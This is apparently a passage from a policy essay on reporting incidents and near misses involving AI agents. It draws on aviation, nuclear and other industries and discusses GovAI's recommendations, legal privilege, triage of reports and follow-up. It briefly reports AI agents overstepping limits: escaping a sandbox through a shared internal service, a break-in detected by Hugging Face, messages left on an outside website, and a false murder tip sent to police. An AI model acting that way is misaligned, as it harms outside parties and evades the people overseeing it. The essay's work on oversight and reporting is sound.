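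The people affected by these incidents get less help. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga counts about 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened. The agencies advise developers to notify those affected, but their document is written for developers and not for, say, a police department that has received a false tip. Mitiga has an interest in this criticism because it sells security services to potential victims, but the delays did happen.

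### Borrowing from other industries

Wei and Heim's study of reporting systems is the broadest comparison available. They looked at nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They sorted the systems by seven features:

- the goal of the system
- who reports, and to whom
- what type of incident it covers
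- how close to harm an event must come
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does afterwards

The first feature, whether a system aims at learning or accountability, affects most of the others. Wei and Heim found that systems which try to do both are rare. An engineer will not volunteer an embarrassing near miss to an agency that might fine her company for it, and a regulator that wants to punish negligence cannot promise to ignore what it hears. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for separate goals. The White House task force seems to be trying to do both, because it wants early warnings but tells companies that it will not tolerate delay or "a failure to take responsibility".

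Their evidence also favours asking several groups for reports. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. In a study of aircraft collisions with birds and other animals, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7% that others had filed. In AI, the contractor that runs a test or the owner of a website may see something the developer has missed. Outside researchers found the messages that OpenAI's agents left on a German website, and Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. California accepts reports from the public but is obliged to review only those from developers.

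Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting, so they cannot say how much reporting contributes to safety. An industry may have built a good reporting system because it was already careful. Their work is a useful guide to designing reporting systems, but it does not show that copying a design will reduce accidents.

A research organisation on AI policy makes more specific proposals. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, recommends that governments

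1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events
4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. try out "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect those who report early and candidly
7. require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

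The first two would close the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed, because the events of May to July were near misses for the outside world and happened during testing. The fourth would have helped the Philadelphia police, who had no way to know that a tip about a murder came from a model. The fifth takes little effort compared with the harm it could prevent, and Anthropic needed such records to search its past test runs.

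The third would cost more, but self-investigation has limits. The outside study of OpenAI's agents had only one week of data. An NTSB for AI could choose which weeks to examine. It would need investigators who understand how developers train models, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers or hope to.

The seventh recommendation matters most for learning. The others help people find out what happened, but an organisation can know what happened and carry on as before, as Babcock & Wilcox did with Bert Dunn's memo. Without some check on what developers change, compulsory reporting of near misses would only produce more records. If a government could implement only part of GovAI's list, it would do better to follow up twenty near misses properly than to collect reports of two thousand.

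### Written records and lawsuits

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, began work on it in 2018 because companies were repeating each other's mistakes. He hoped that companies and governments would contribute, but in June 2026 he admitted that this had mostly not happened. Wei and Heim likewise found that most of the database's top contributors came from civil society, and that independent databases often lack the detail people need to learn from an event.

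McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames the law for discouraging companies from writing about AI failures. A plaintiff suing for damages has to show harm, and a court can order a company to hand over its list of incidents, which records harms along with the company's own explanation of each. The companies that understand AI failures best therefore have the most reason not to write about them. McGregor points to a trial in March 2026 in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar cases waiting.

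Existing protections are limited. California's exemption from public records requests does not by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the same documents from the developer. The federal practices call for companies to keep extensive evidence and write a report after each incident, but do not mention legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers. The National Law Review article advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate to preserve that privilege.

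McGregor proposes that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This would probably lead to more fixes than silence would. But engineers who receive only the requirements wouldn't learn the reasons for them, and other developers would receive neither the requirements nor the reasons. He also suggests that governments start with security incidents, for which confidential sharing is already normal, and widen the scope later. That seems sensible, although the false tip to the police would not be covered at first.

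Aviation has a better solution. American law bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a suit for damages, but they can still use the underlying facts. So passengers' families can sue an airline, and investigators can write frankly about the cause. A safe harbour for AI could similarly protect a developer's candid analysis while allowing its logs to be used as evidence. If it protected the logs too, a company could keep evidence of its own negligence out of court by reporting it.

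Fear of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. The case for protecting reports from use in lawsuits is therefore strongest for near misses. Nobody has suffered much damage, so potential plaintiffs lose little, and without protection the report might never be written.

### Too many events to investigate

AI agents can produce more events than any other industry has had to handle. If a developer runs a million test tasks a month and an agent breaks a minor rule in 2% of them, that makes 20,000 events. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 3,300 hours, a month's work for about 22 analysts, before any proper investigation began. If five such developers reported all their events to a government office, it would receive 100,000 a month, nearly as many as NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received in all of 2023.

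Other industries manage the volume of reports by sorting them. The NRC's contractor, for example, screens out most event reports before analysts score the rest. Reports about AI agents could be screened in a similar way, based on what the agent could have reached and what stopped it. A log entry is enough when an agent tries and fails to get past a restriction in a sealed sandbox, but the incident needs an investigation if the agent found a working password to a hospital's records and happened not to use it.

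Because events repeat, investigating them also takes less work than their number suggests. Thousands of agents may be copies of one model working in copies of one environment, so a single misconfigured connection can cause thousands of events. If the 20,000 events came from 40 faults, the developer would need to investigate 40 faults. Software can do much of the work of grouping events by fault, and the count for each fault is useful because it shows how often luck or another safeguard was needed to prevent harm.

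People who sort near misses may set aside the wrong ones. NASA gave falling foam low priority as an "in family" event because it was familiar, and an AI developer could do the same with agents that send each other messages. A rare event can also matter more than a common one, since a single false tip from a model to the police can waste detectives' time. A regulator could guard against both problems by having outsiders review a random sample of the events the developer has set aside.

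The number of reports it would create is a good reason not to make every oddity reportable within days, but a weak reason to exclude near misses, because the agencies' definition already requires a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. It is uncertain whether companies can apply that wording consistently, and they will need worked examples.

### Reports that help competitors

A detailed account of a failure can show competitors how an AI company trains its models, which tests it runs and what it plans to release. Nuclear companies had less reason to worry about this, because in 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own area. Airlines are a closer parallel because they compete for the same passengers, yet since 1976 their pilots have reported near misses to a system whose database competitors can read.

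Developers can usually share the useful lesson from a near miss without revealing secrets. For example, a developer can explain that agents escaped through a shared internal service without describing the model involved. It can also wait to publish details of a software flaw until the software's maker has fixed it, which keeps those details from attackers in the meantime.

Developers also share an interest in avoiding disasters. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against all of them. The same may be true of AI. Anthropic's October disclosures brought new demands on every American developer.

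Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about exploitable flaws, threats such as unauthorised access to their models, and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute noted that it was unclear how the companies were using the agreement. It may be working well in private, but no one has reported that OpenAI's warnings of May and June 2026 reached its competitors through it. The agreement's categories mostly concern what a model can do or what outsiders might do to it. A company would find it more embarrassing to report that it had left a connection open and its own agents had used it.

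### When a report changes nothing

Reporting may not help developers learn. Most NASA managers seldom contributed to or used the agency's database of lessons. Similarly, a developer could file a perfect report within 72 hours without changing its test environments.

This objection is right about reports on their own. California's law requires a developer to describe a critical incident in a "short and plain statement", but its reporting section does not require the developer to describe any remedy. The European code does call for corrective actions, but a company can list a weak one, such as a reminder to staff, or a stronger one, such as a redesigned sandbox.

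The older systems require more of organisations after a report than before it. INPO sends people to look at the plant, and the Department of Transportation has to tell the NTSB in writing whether it will act. Either approach would suit AI developers, but written answers would be easier to start with. When a developer reports a serious near miss, the authority could send the other developers a description without the company's name, and ask each to reply within 90 days saying what it checked, found and changed. "We checked and do not have this fault" would be an acceptable answer if the developer could show how it had checked.

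The value of sharing depends heavily on those answers. In the example of the five developers, suppose that two of the four that receive the warning fix the fault, while the other two file it and wait until they have an event of their own. The chance of at least one accident is then

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

which is lower than the 41% without any sharing but well above the 10% that the companies could have had. All four would have received the same report, and a regulator who counted only reports sent and received would see no difference between them.
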